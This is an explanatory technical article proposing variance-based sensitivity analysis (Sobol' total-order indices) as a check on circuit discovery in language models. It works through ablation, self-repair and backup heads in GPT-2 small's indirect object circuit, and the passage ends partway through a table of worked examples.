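# Variance-based sensitivity analysis as a check on circuit discovery in language models

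## What are circuit discovery and sensitivity analysis?

Circuit discovery is a practice within mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Researchers take a task that a language model can do and look for the few internal parts responsible for most of its performance on that task. They usually do this by switching parts off and measuring how much worse the model performs. Sensitivity analysis, an older practice from statistics and scientific modelling, divides the variation in a simulator's output among the simulator's uncertain inputs.

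In both circuit discovery and sensitivity analysis, a part that matters can appear to have no effect when an analyst changes it alone, because its effect depends on the state of the other parts. Modellers responded with variance-based measures such as the total-order index, which counts both a factor's effect by itself and its effects in combination with other factors. Whether this index can also help find such parts in circuits is an open question.

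### The transformer as a sum of components

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. Most circuit work now uses the description given by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which calls the vector at each token position the residual stream. The stream starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back, so at any depth the stream is the original encoding plus every output so far. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

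Two main kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its attention pattern sets how much comes from each. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer transforms the vector at each position without using the vectors at other positions. GPT-2 small, the model that circuit researchers have studied most, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

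Each component adds a separate term to the residual stream, so a researcher can replace one term and run the rest of the model. Later layers read the altered stream and change their own outputs in response, so the effect of removing several components together need not equal the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

### Ablation, noising and denoising

The running example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. They measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor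 of the correct name, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Ablating a component means replacing its output during a run. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over some set of prompts, and resample ablation with its output on one other prompt. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a kind of constant offset. They instead used means computed on sentences with three unrelated names. Such a mean preserves what the sentences share, including their grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but removes information about which name it should be. The choice of replacement can change which circuit a researcher finds.

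Swapping in values from another run is also called activation patching, and it can be done in two directions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call these noising and denoising in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Noising starts from a run on the ordinary, "clean" prompt and overwrites part of it with values from a corrupted prompt. If performance drops, that part was necessary. Denoising starts from a run on the corrupted prompt and restores part of the clean run. If the right answer comes back, that part was enough to produce it. A typical corruption of the example sentence changes the second "John" to "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

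Noising and denoising can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score for "Prize" when both words are present. Noising identifies both the head and the neuron, since losing either one breaks the answer. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head does nothing while "Peace" is still corrupted. When either of two parts could produce the answer alone, denoising identifies both and noising misses them. Zero and mean ablation are like noising in that they start from a clean run and show what breaks.

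### The indirect object circuit

A circuit is a small set of a model's components, with the connections between them, that is said to carry out a given task. The connections are called edges, and a model has many because each component can use the output of every earlier one. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small.

Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads. Together, the heads find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The table lists the heads roughly in the order that information passes through them.

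| Role | Heads | What they do in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" onto the next word, "went" |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and so register that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from that name |
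| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Do the reverse, lowering the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute little until a researcher ablates the name movers |

Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output. They used path patching, a refined form of patching that changes a head's contribution along chosen routes only and holds the other heads fixed. Patching the direct route from each head to the logits identified the name movers, patching the routes into the name movers identified the S-inhibition heads, and so on towards the input. They then tested the proposed roles separately. When given a name, each name mover ranked it among its top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. The analysis left the MLP layers untouched, so it describes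 only the attention heads.

How good is such a circuit? Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit and still got 87% of the original logit difference. To compare tasks with different scales, Hanna and colleagues normalise the score as

(m − b′) / (b − b′),

where m is the circuit's performance, b the full model's performance on clean prompts and b′ its performance on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means that the circuit recovers everything.

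A faithful circuit can still leave things out. If a model had two identical routes to the answer, either route alone would score perfectly. Completeness is the stricter requirement that the circuit contain every component that can carry the task, backups included. To test for it, Wang and colleagues take a subset K of the circuit C and ablate it twice, once in the circuit alone and once in the full model M. Writing F for the average logit difference, they require

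|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

to be small for every K. If the full model holds up much better than the circuit does, something outside the circuit must be doing the work. The trouble is the word "every": 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The circuit passed when the researchers chose K at random or removed one role at a time, and failed when they searched for the worst case.

This 2022 result concerns a model of 117 million parameters, tiny by present standards, but it remains a common test case. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, call the task one of the most studied in the field. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the answer is a single token and the model gets some prompts wrong, about a fifth of them in that study's run. Researchers can also compare their results with the published circuit. Zhang, Zhao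 and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, support a new method partly by showing that its ten top-ranked heads all belong to that circuit. This is reasonable evidence that the method finds what earlier methods found, but weaker evidence that it finds everything, because the 2022 circuit may itself be incomplete.

### Automated discovery

Finding a circuit by hand takes months of patching, so researchers have automated the search in three main ways.

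The first is greedy removal. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC, which starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it takes the incoming edges one by one and replaces the value on the edge with the value from a corrupted prompt. It then measures how much further the model's predictions have moved from the original ones, and permanently removes the edge if the increase is below a threshold. On a task about completing year ranges, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had also found all 68. The algorithm needs at least one run of the model per edge.

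Attribution patching avoids that cost with calculus. If e is the value on an edge and L the performance measure, the effect of corrupting the edge is approximately

(e_corrupt − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e.

Two forward runs and one backward run give this quantity for every edge at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, ranked edges this way and on average recovered published circuits better than ACDC did, even though the approximation was poor. On one small model, the estimated effects explained only 27% of the variance in the true ones, partly because a gradient can be zero at the clean value even when a larger change would matter. Hanna and colleagues propose a variant, EAP-IG, that averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs and finds more faithful circuits on many tasks.

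Learned-mask methods search for circuits by optimisation. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives each edge an adjustable number between 0 and 1 that blends its corrupted and clean values. Training adjusts these numbers to find a circuit that matches the full model with as few edges as possible, and a final step rounds them to 0 or 1. On a varied version of the indirect object task, the method found circuits with 2.65 times fewer edges than the next-best method at equal faithfulness. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a similar advantage for learned masks over gradient scores. In the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, gradient and mask methods do best at locating circuits.

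These methods mostly score each part while the rest of the model is intact. Gradient methods estimate the effect of corrupting one edge while the others stay clean. ACDC differs slightly because it tests later edges after removing earlier ones. Learned masks differ most because they adjust all the edges together, but their size penalty discourages keeping a component that merely duplicates another. Researchers do ablate many components at once, but mainly at the end, to check a circuit they have already found.

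In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe patching components independently as standard practice. They note that patching several together would add an interaction term for each pair. They omit these terms because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components, and because the terms do not change the ranking of individual components. The ranking is unaffected only if a component's importance means its effect when patched alone, and compensation casts doubt on that assumption.

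There is also some evidence that automated methods return one of several workable circuits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC repeatedly on a copying task in five models and extracted 75 circuits, which differed in structure but were largely interchangeable in function. One explanation they offer is that a model can route the same computation through redundant paths, so a greedy search has to choose between edges that are each dispensable.

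### Sensitivity analysis

A simulator is a program that imitates a real system, like a climate or a river basin. Its factors are the inputs and settings whose true values are uncertain, such as next month's rainfall or how fast the soil absorbs water. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty in the output.

The simplest approach is one-at-a-time analysis. The analyst fixes a baseline, changes one factor, records the effect, and resets that factor before changing the next. This takes few model runs and is easy to interpret, but it cannot detect interactions. Take a flood model with a baseline of light rain on dry ground. Heavy rain soaks into dry ground, and light rain produces little runoff even on wet ground, so both factors look unimportant, although heavy rain on wet ground causes a flood. From a baseline of heavy rain on wet ground, changing either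 factor prevents the flood, so each looks decisive. Noising and denoising give different results for the same reason, since they start from opposite baselines. The problem gets worse as the number of factors grows. With five factors, the region enclosed by the points tested is under 1% of the space of possible combinations.

Global analysis varies all the factors together. The analyst draws random combinations of their values, runs the simulator on each, and divides the output's variance among the factors. A factor's first-order index is the share of the variance it explains alone, after averaging over the other factors. Its total-order index also includes the share due to its interactions with them.

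In a language model, the components are the factors, and performance on the task, usually measured by the logit difference, is the output. A mask records which components the researcher keeps (1) and which the researcher ablates (0) in a given run. The baseline is the full model, whose mask is all ones. Single ablation changes one entry to 0, so it is a one-at-a-time analysis. A global analysis would draw whole masks at random, keeping each component with probability p and ablating it with probability q = 1 − p. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10⁴³ possible masks, too many to test without sampling.

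The analogy is imperfect because the ranges in a flood model represent real uncertainty about rain and soil, whereas the experimenter knows whether an attention head is switched on. All the variance comes from the experimenter's choice to switch components off, so the indices depend on how often that happens and on what replaces the missing outputs.

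## Why can removing one component at a time miss part of a circuit?

Suppose a model can get the right answer through either component A or component B. Ablating only A doesn't change the answer, because B still supplies it, and the same holds for ablating only B. Both components therefore score zero, although the model fails when both are ablated.

Let a be 1 when the researcher keeps A and 0 when the researcher ablates it, define b in the same way for B, and let Y be 1 when the answer is right. The two paths form an OR gate:

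Y = a + b − ab.

The last term is an interaction, which makes the effect of each component depend on the state of the other. When b = 1, Y = 1 whatever happens to A. If the model instead needs both components, they form an AND gate, Y = ab, and removing either one breaks the answer. The table shows A's score under the two directions of patching.

| Test of A | OR gate | AND gate |
|---|---|---|
| Noising: corrupt A while B is clean | 0 | 1 |
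| Denoising: restore A while B is corrupted | 1 | 0 |

Noising therefore misses OR-like structure, and denoising misses AND-like structure. Heimersheim and Nanda associate OR gates with redundant heads and AND gates with heads that depend on earlier ones, and the indirect object circuit has both kinds of head.

Running both sweeps helps, but they can still miss some components. Suppose the answer also needs a third component, C, which works alongside A and B rather than feeding into them, so that Y = c(a + b − ab). Corrupting A alone doesn't change Y because B is still intact, and restoring A alone doesn't change it because C is still corrupted. The same is true of B, so both components score zero in both sweeps. Detecting their effect requires changing several components in the same run.

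Greedy search has a different problem with such pairs. ACDC removes whichever path it tests first, then keeps the other because it has become essential. The resulting circuit is faithful but incomplete, and the order of testing determines which path it contains. Many of the edges that differed among the circuits Makou and colleagues extracted were dispensable. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most of the test conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

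### Backups in trained models

Wang and colleagues found redundancy while checking their indirect object circuit for heads they had missed. They ablated all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated the path patching that had first identified the name movers and found that other heads were now writing the answer. They kept the eight with the largest effect and called them backup name movers. Four of these behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two mostly copy the subject, "John".

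The difference between single and joint ablation was even larger for the MLP layers. GPT-2 small still did the task well without any one MLP layer except the first, but it could not do the task at all when the other eleven were removed together.

Testing faithfulness alone would not have exposed the missing backup heads. Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads, and its logit difference came within 0.1 of the full model's 3.56. The 26-head circuit, which includes the backup heads, fell short by 0.46. Only the completeness test revealed the smaller circuit's gaps. In the worst case the researchers found for the larger circuit on that test, the logit differences of the circuit and the model were 3.09 apart.

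Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups arose from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards robustness to missing parts. However, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore cannot be the general explanation, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

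McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", to compare two measures of each layer's importance. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. Its total effect is how far that logit falls when a researcher ablates the layer and lets the outputs of later layers change. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of input they may need.

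Two downstream reactions explained the gap. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before, which gave the Hydra effect its name. Late MLP layers that normally reduce the top answer's logit also reduced it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line relating it to the direct effect explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response at that layer came from MLPs suppressing the answer less, and very little came from attention heads contributing more.

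Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved to ordinary text, running up to a million tokens of The Pile, a large training dataset, through models from several families. They resample-ablated one attention head at a time and defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

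If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablation. On some tokens, removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

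Part of the repair involved no other component reacting at all. Before computing logits, these models divide the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, a step called LayerNorm. A head that favours the right answer tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shrinks the stream, and dividing by a smaller number amplifies whatever remains. If S is the divisor before ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then for a head in the last layer

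change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 15 and S/S′ is 1.02, losing a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only about 0.21. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimated that this rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. Its strength depends on the type of ablation. Among the tokens where one head in a small model mattered most, S/S′ was above 1 for 91% under resample ablation and for all of them under zero ablation.

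Another part came from what they call anti-erasure. Some MLP neurons partly cancel what an earlier head writes. If the head adds x to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most active neuron repaired at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt, and many others shifted slightly in both directions. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear explanation.

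They were not very worried about the consequences for circuit discovery. A researcher only has to decide whether a component belongs in the circuit, and a few components matter so much more than the rest that they stand out even when others partly compensate for their removal. This is a reasonable defence of single ablation for finding name movers, but a much weaker one for finding the backups, whose own scores can be close to zero while the name movers are working.

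### Interactions inside patching scores

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that self-repair is part of a more general problem, which is that the standard noising score contains an interaction term by construction. Their argument comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides a cause's effect among the paths it takes.

Here, the cause is the change from a corrupted prompt to a clean one. One route runs through the component under study. The other runs around it, through the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer. Let Y(r, m) be the model's performance, where r is 1 if the rest of the model receives the clean prompt and m is 1 if the component has its clean value. Then

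noising score = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)

denoising score = Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)

interaction = Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).

The noising score equals the denoising score plus the interaction. For the two gates described earlier, where B represents the rest of the model, the interaction is −1 for OR and +1 for AND.

In GPT-2 small, the interaction term can be nearly as large as the effect itself. Head 9.9 (head 9 in layer 9), one of the name movers, had a denoising score of 2.575 over 1,000 pairs of prompts, the highest of all 144 heads. Its interaction was −2.281, so its noising score was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers ranked between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising.

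Denoising can also miss part of a circuit. The circuit has nine heads that detect the repeated name, and noising places all of them among the top 26. Denoising leaves out eight of the nine because the corrupted prompts had three different names, so there was no repeated name to detect.

How much the two rankings differ depends on the task and the prompts. The interaction grows with the change in the component's output, the change in everything that bypasses it, and the curvature of the later computation. The interaction is zero if later layers just add the two changes together. On a grammar task where the clean and corrupted prompts differed by one word, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small. On the indirect object task, where the corrupted prompts used three random names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

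Researchers often check discovery methods on small transformers compiled from written programs, because the right circuit is known in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 of these models and found essentially no interaction between components in 99 of them. A method that recovers those circuits perfectly may still fail on a trained model with backup components.

The effect of ablating several components together includes interaction terms for pairs and larger groups, which cannot be calculated from single-ablation scores. In GPT-2 small, ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated, because those heads then pushed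 the output towards the wrong name.

Joint ablation also shows in more detail how the backups behave. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much each head mattered before and after they ablated the name movers. Head 10.2 fits the usual description of a backup, since its effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But for three of the four heads that most resemble name movers, the effect changed by 0.02 at most, so a head that resembles a name mover evidently does not always compensate for the loss of name movers. The largest change they report was in head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, which went from −1.25 to 0.27.

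### Ablation as a dose

An ablation compares two states of a component, intact and removed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this is why compensation has looked like a reaction to damage. With only two measurements, a researcher cannot tell whether a component switched on after the loss or had been responding in proportion to the signal all along, so Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in steps.

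In their main task, a model judges whether a statement is true or false. The statements come in pairs that differ only in the fact asserted. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral with seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons responsible for more than half of the model's total effect on the verdict.

Suppose a core neuron has activation a on the statement given and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m. A dose λ sets the neuron to

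m + λ(a − a′)/2.

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. At 0 the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value it would have on the opposite statement. Any ablation corresponds to some dose, but the researcher does not choose which. If a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to zero is a dose of −2 for the true statement, which is a stronger signal of falsehood than the false statement produces. Mean ablation is close to a dose of 0 on average, but can be far from it for individual pairs.

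With the core held at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution of one later unit at a time. Most of these units were single neurons, and the rest were narrower parts of attention heads or MLP layers. They replaced the unit's activation with the one it takes on the partner statement under the matching dose, and recorded how much of the margin between right and wrong verdicts this removed. A positive contribution means that the unit supports the verdict. For doses between −1 and +1, the contributions roughly followed a straight line:

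contribution = own + gain × dose.

"Own" is the unit's contribution when the core carries no information about truth, and the gain is how strongly the unit depends on the core. Units with negative gain are counterweights, and units with positive gain are relays.

One neuron in the last layers of the Qwen model has an own contribution of −1.79 and a gain of −1.16. The line gives a contribution of −2.95 in the intact model, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 when the core is fully inverted. The neuron opposes the verdict at all three doses, but a researcher who recorded only the change would see an increase of 2.3 and might well call it a backup.

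Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 (84%) had gains reliably different from zero; 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Ahmad and colleagues had picked units whose weights promote or suppress words like "true" and "wrong", so this percentage can't be generalized to all units. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance depending on the model. Adding a quadratic term improved the predictions but barely changed the estimated gains. The straight line is a good approximation over this range but fails beyond a dose of −1, where the response levels off.

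They repeated the experiment on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. Two others hardly responded. The tenth, head 11.10, had a curved response that became linear when the researchers also controlled head 10.7. Head 10.7 had the largest gain, at −0.89, seven times the next largest. Earlier research had identified it as a head that suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict. Its effect also changed the most in the joint ablations by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, so two different experiments point to the same main source of compensation in this circuit.

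LayerNorm rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response of the strongest counterweight in each of three models. This is compatible with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda reported, because the interventions differ. Deleting a component usually shrinks the residual stream, but replacing a neuron's signal with its opposite need not. Ahmad and colleagues accept that anyone who deletes components still has to control for rescaling.

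### Standing opposition or a switch?

Earlier studies often described backups as heads that stay idle until the main heads are removed. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components already counteract the main ones in the intact model, and that ablation only ends this opposition. Both accounts can predict the same ablation effect, as in two toy models where removing the main head lowers the logit difference by 0.3. In each, the main head adds 1 to the logit difference. In the first, a second component subtracts 0.7 while the main head is active, so removing the main head lowers the total from 0.3 to 0. In the second, that component adds 0.7 only when the main head is missing, so the total falls from 1 to 0.7.

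| Run | Standing opponent | Idle backup |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both | 0.3 | 1 |
| Ablate the main head | 0 | 0.7 |
| Ablate the second component | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the main head lowers the score by 0.3 in either model, but by 1 if the second component is already gone. Single ablation therefore understates the main head's effect in both models, and the interaction is −0.7. In the model with an opponent, ablating the opponent alone raises the score by 0.7, so a researcher who looks for large effects of either sign will find it, but in the model with an idle backup, ablating the backup alone changes nothing.

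Real heads resemble both toy models to varying degrees. Head 10.7 is close to the opponent, head 10.2 is closer to the backup, and head 11.2 changes from one role to the other. In this circuit, reduced opposition has a larger effect than backup. Ablating the name movers shifts the effect of head 10.7 by 1.52, compared with 0.26 for head 10.2. The results in Chinchilla fit this pattern, since compensation there was most regular where MLPs reduced their opposition.

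The dose law also covers units that never oppose the answer, since a counterweight is any unit whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. One neuron in the Mistral model has an own contribution of 0.095 and a gain of −0.093. By the fitted line, it contributes 0.002 in the intact model, 0.095 at the midpoint and 0.188 at full inversion. Most researchers would call this neuron a backup. Under the dose law, its gain was already present in the intact model and happened to nearly cancel its own contribution.

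Under both accounts, a component can be idle in the intact model, but they differ on how it responds when the core is weakened. If the gain is constant, even a slight weakening raises the component's contribution in proportion. If the component acts as a switch, its contribution stays flat until the signal falls past some threshold, then rises. An experiment could distinguish the two by weakening the core in many small steps and measuring the components that look idle at first.

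Some evidence favours the constant gain. The responses Ahmad and colleagues measured at five doses were nearly linear. The size of a unit's gain also correlated with how well its input weights matched the core's output (0.55 to 0.82, depending on the model). This suggests a connection built into the trained network, although the same weights predicted the unit's effect in the intact model about equally well. Rushing and Nanda's experiment is compatible with either account. When they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups began to move names. Something written between those layers must therefore usually suppress the backups, but the result does not show whether it does so gradually or all at once.

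Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that become active only after an ablation. On the true-or-false task, they selected units by vocabulary, which could have missed such components. On the indirect object task, they varied only two of the three name movers, so they would not have detected a head that responds only to the loss of all three. Head 10.6 may be such a head. It hardly responded to the dose, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its effect rose by 0.10 when they ablated the whole group. The two experiments measure effects differently, so varying all three name movers together would be a better test.

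Masks that only keep or ablate components cannot show whether the output changes linearly or abruptly between those two settings, because both kinds of response can give the same outputs at both settings. These masks can still detect the interaction between components, which is present in either case.

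## What does a total-order index measure, and would it catch a hidden backup?

When the factors are components that a random mask keeps or ablates, a total-order index averages the squared effect of ablating one component over many states of the others. In some of those states, the components that a backup stands in for are also ablated, so the backup can score well above zero even if ablating it alone changes nothing. Its score depends mostly on how often the masks ablate those other components.

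### Dividing the variance

The idea goes back to crop trials. *Sobol’ Indices* (Owen, 2016) introduces it with made-up potato yields for three fertilisers and four varieties. The average yield is 123 kg. The third fertiliser adds 19.4 kg to that on average, and the fourth variety adds 13.3 kg. If the two effects were additive, that fertiliser on that variety would give 155.7 kg. The plot yields only 145 kg, so the interaction between them is −10.7 kg.

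The same bookkeeping works for any function of independent factors. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding used it in 1948, and the mathematician Ilya Sobol′ obtained the same decomposition in 1969 and later built sensitivity indices on it. Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, writes a function f of n factors as

f = f₀ + Σ fᵢ + Σ fᵢⱼ + … + f₁₂…ₙ.

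Here f₀ is the average output, fᵢ is the average adjustment for the value of factor i, and fᵢⱼ is the further adjustment for the values of i and j together. The sum continues through groups of three and more. Each term averages to zero over any one of its own factors, which makes the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the whole:

Var(f) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…ₙ.

A total-order index requires independent factors. Modellers often can't guarantee independence because some inputs vary together, as rainfall and soil moisture tend to. In circuit discovery, the researcher can easily make the masks independent by deciding at random, separately for each component, whether to mask it.

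In the OR pair, Y = a + b − ab, either component is enough for the right answer. With p = 0.5, the four possible masks are equally likely and the average output is 0.75.

| Mask (a, b) | Y | Average | A's term | B's term | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

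Each of the last three columns has a variance of 1/16, and Y has a variance of 3/16. So A alone, B alone and their interaction each explain a third of Y's variance.

### The two indices

The first-order index of factor i is its own term's share of the variance, Sᵢ = Vᵢ / Var(f). The total-order index, S_Tᵢ, is the sum of the shares of every term that includes i. In the OR pair, each component has a first-order index of 1/3 and a total-order index of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3.

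Two equivalent definitions make the indices easier to interpret:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | zᵢ]) / Var(f)

S_Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all factors except i)] / Var(f).

The first-order index of factor i is the average share of the variance that would disappear if we knew the value of i. Its total-order index is the average share that would remain if we knew the value of every other factor but not i.

Sobol′ gives a chemical example of why first-order indices aren't enough. If two factors are the amounts of two elements, and the output depends mainly on a compound containing both, each element's first-order index can be much smaller than the index for the pair. An analyst could in principle list every interaction, but n factors have 2ⁿ − 1 terms, so the heads of GPT-2 small have about as many terms as masks. Homma and Saltelli (1996), in *Importance measures in global sensitivity analysis of nonlinear models*,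 developed Sobol′'s measures into the total-order index, a single number per factor that includes its interactions of every order. An analyst can estimate it from the outputs of ordinary runs without computing individual terms.

Researchers have already used these indices on neural networks, but on inputs instead of internal components. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) randomly masked regions of an image and measured how the classifier's score varied. They were addressing a problem that also affects single ablation. Covering one eye or the mouth in a photograph may barely lower the score for a face, while covering both may lower it a lot. They read a large gap between a region's two indices as a sign of strong interaction. In a picture of a lynx, the ear tips mattered only when an eye was visible.

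### What the index averages over

Let f(z) be the average logit difference, over a fixed set of prompts, when the researcher runs the model with mask z. For any state of the other components, the effect of component i is

dᵢ = f(z with i kept) − f(z with i ablated),

which is positive when the component helps. Now hold the other entries of the mask still and toss the coin for i. The output takes one value with probability p and another, dᵢ away from it, with probability q. A quantity like that has variance pq·dᵢ². Averaging over the states of the other components and dividing by the total variance gives

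S_Tᵢ = pq · E[dᵢ²] / Var(f).

The first-order index uses the same effects but averages them before squaring:

Sᵢ = pq · (E[dᵢ])² / Var(f).

Sobol′'s general formula gives the same result. It takes half the mean squared difference between two runs that share every factor except i, which the analyst redraws for the second run. Two tosses of the coin differ with probability 2pq, and half of that is pq.

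Subtracting one index from the other gives

S_Tᵢ − Sᵢ = pq · Var(dᵢ) / Var(f).

The gap between the two indices therefore measures how much the effect of ablating a component depends on the state of the others. If the effect were always the same, the indices would be equal and a single ablation would have revealed the effect.

A single ablation measures one term of this average, the value of dᵢ when every other component is present. In a model with 144 heads, a random mask leaves the other 143 all present with probability p¹⁴³. That is about one mask in four at p = 0.99, three in ten million at p = 0.9, and one in 10⁴³ at p = 0.5. An index computed at p = 0.5 therefore contains almost no information about the intact model.

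Sobol′ distinguishes local sensitivity, which concerns one particular solution of a model, from global sensitivity, which concerns the model over its whole range of inputs. Similarly, single ablation measures how the intact model depends on a component, while the total-order index measures how a large family of damaged models depends on it. A hidden backup makes a difference only in damaged models, so only the index could find it. But a component can also matter in damaged models for reasons that have little to do with how the intact model does the task.

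### Worked cases

In the OR pair, ablating A makes a difference of 1 when B is missing and 0 otherwise, so E[d] and E[d²] both equal q. The answer fails only when both are missing, so the variance is q²(1 − q²). Putting these into the two formulas gives

S_T = 1/(1 + q) and S = q/(1 + q).

At p = 0.5, the total-order index is 0.67 and the first-order index 0.33. At p = 0.9 they are 0.91 and 0.09.

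The rise from 0.67 to 0.91 does not mean that the pair is easier to find at p = 0.9. The answer now fails in only 1% of masks, and the index is a share of the little variance that this produces. A real model has other components that also affect the output. Suppose a third component, C, adds 1 to the score independently, so that f = a + b − ab + c. Each member of the OR pair then has

S_T = q/(1 + q + q²) and S = q²/(1 + q + q²).

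Now the total-order index falls from 0.29 at p = 0.5 to 0.09 at p = 0.9, and the first-order index from 0.14 to 0.009. The table also includes several other small models. The third column gives d when every other component is present, which is what single ablation measures.

| Model | Component | Single ablation | S, p = 0.5 | S_T, p = 0.5 | S, p = 0.9 | S_T, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
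| OR pair | A or B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| OR pair plus C | A or B | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| | C | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
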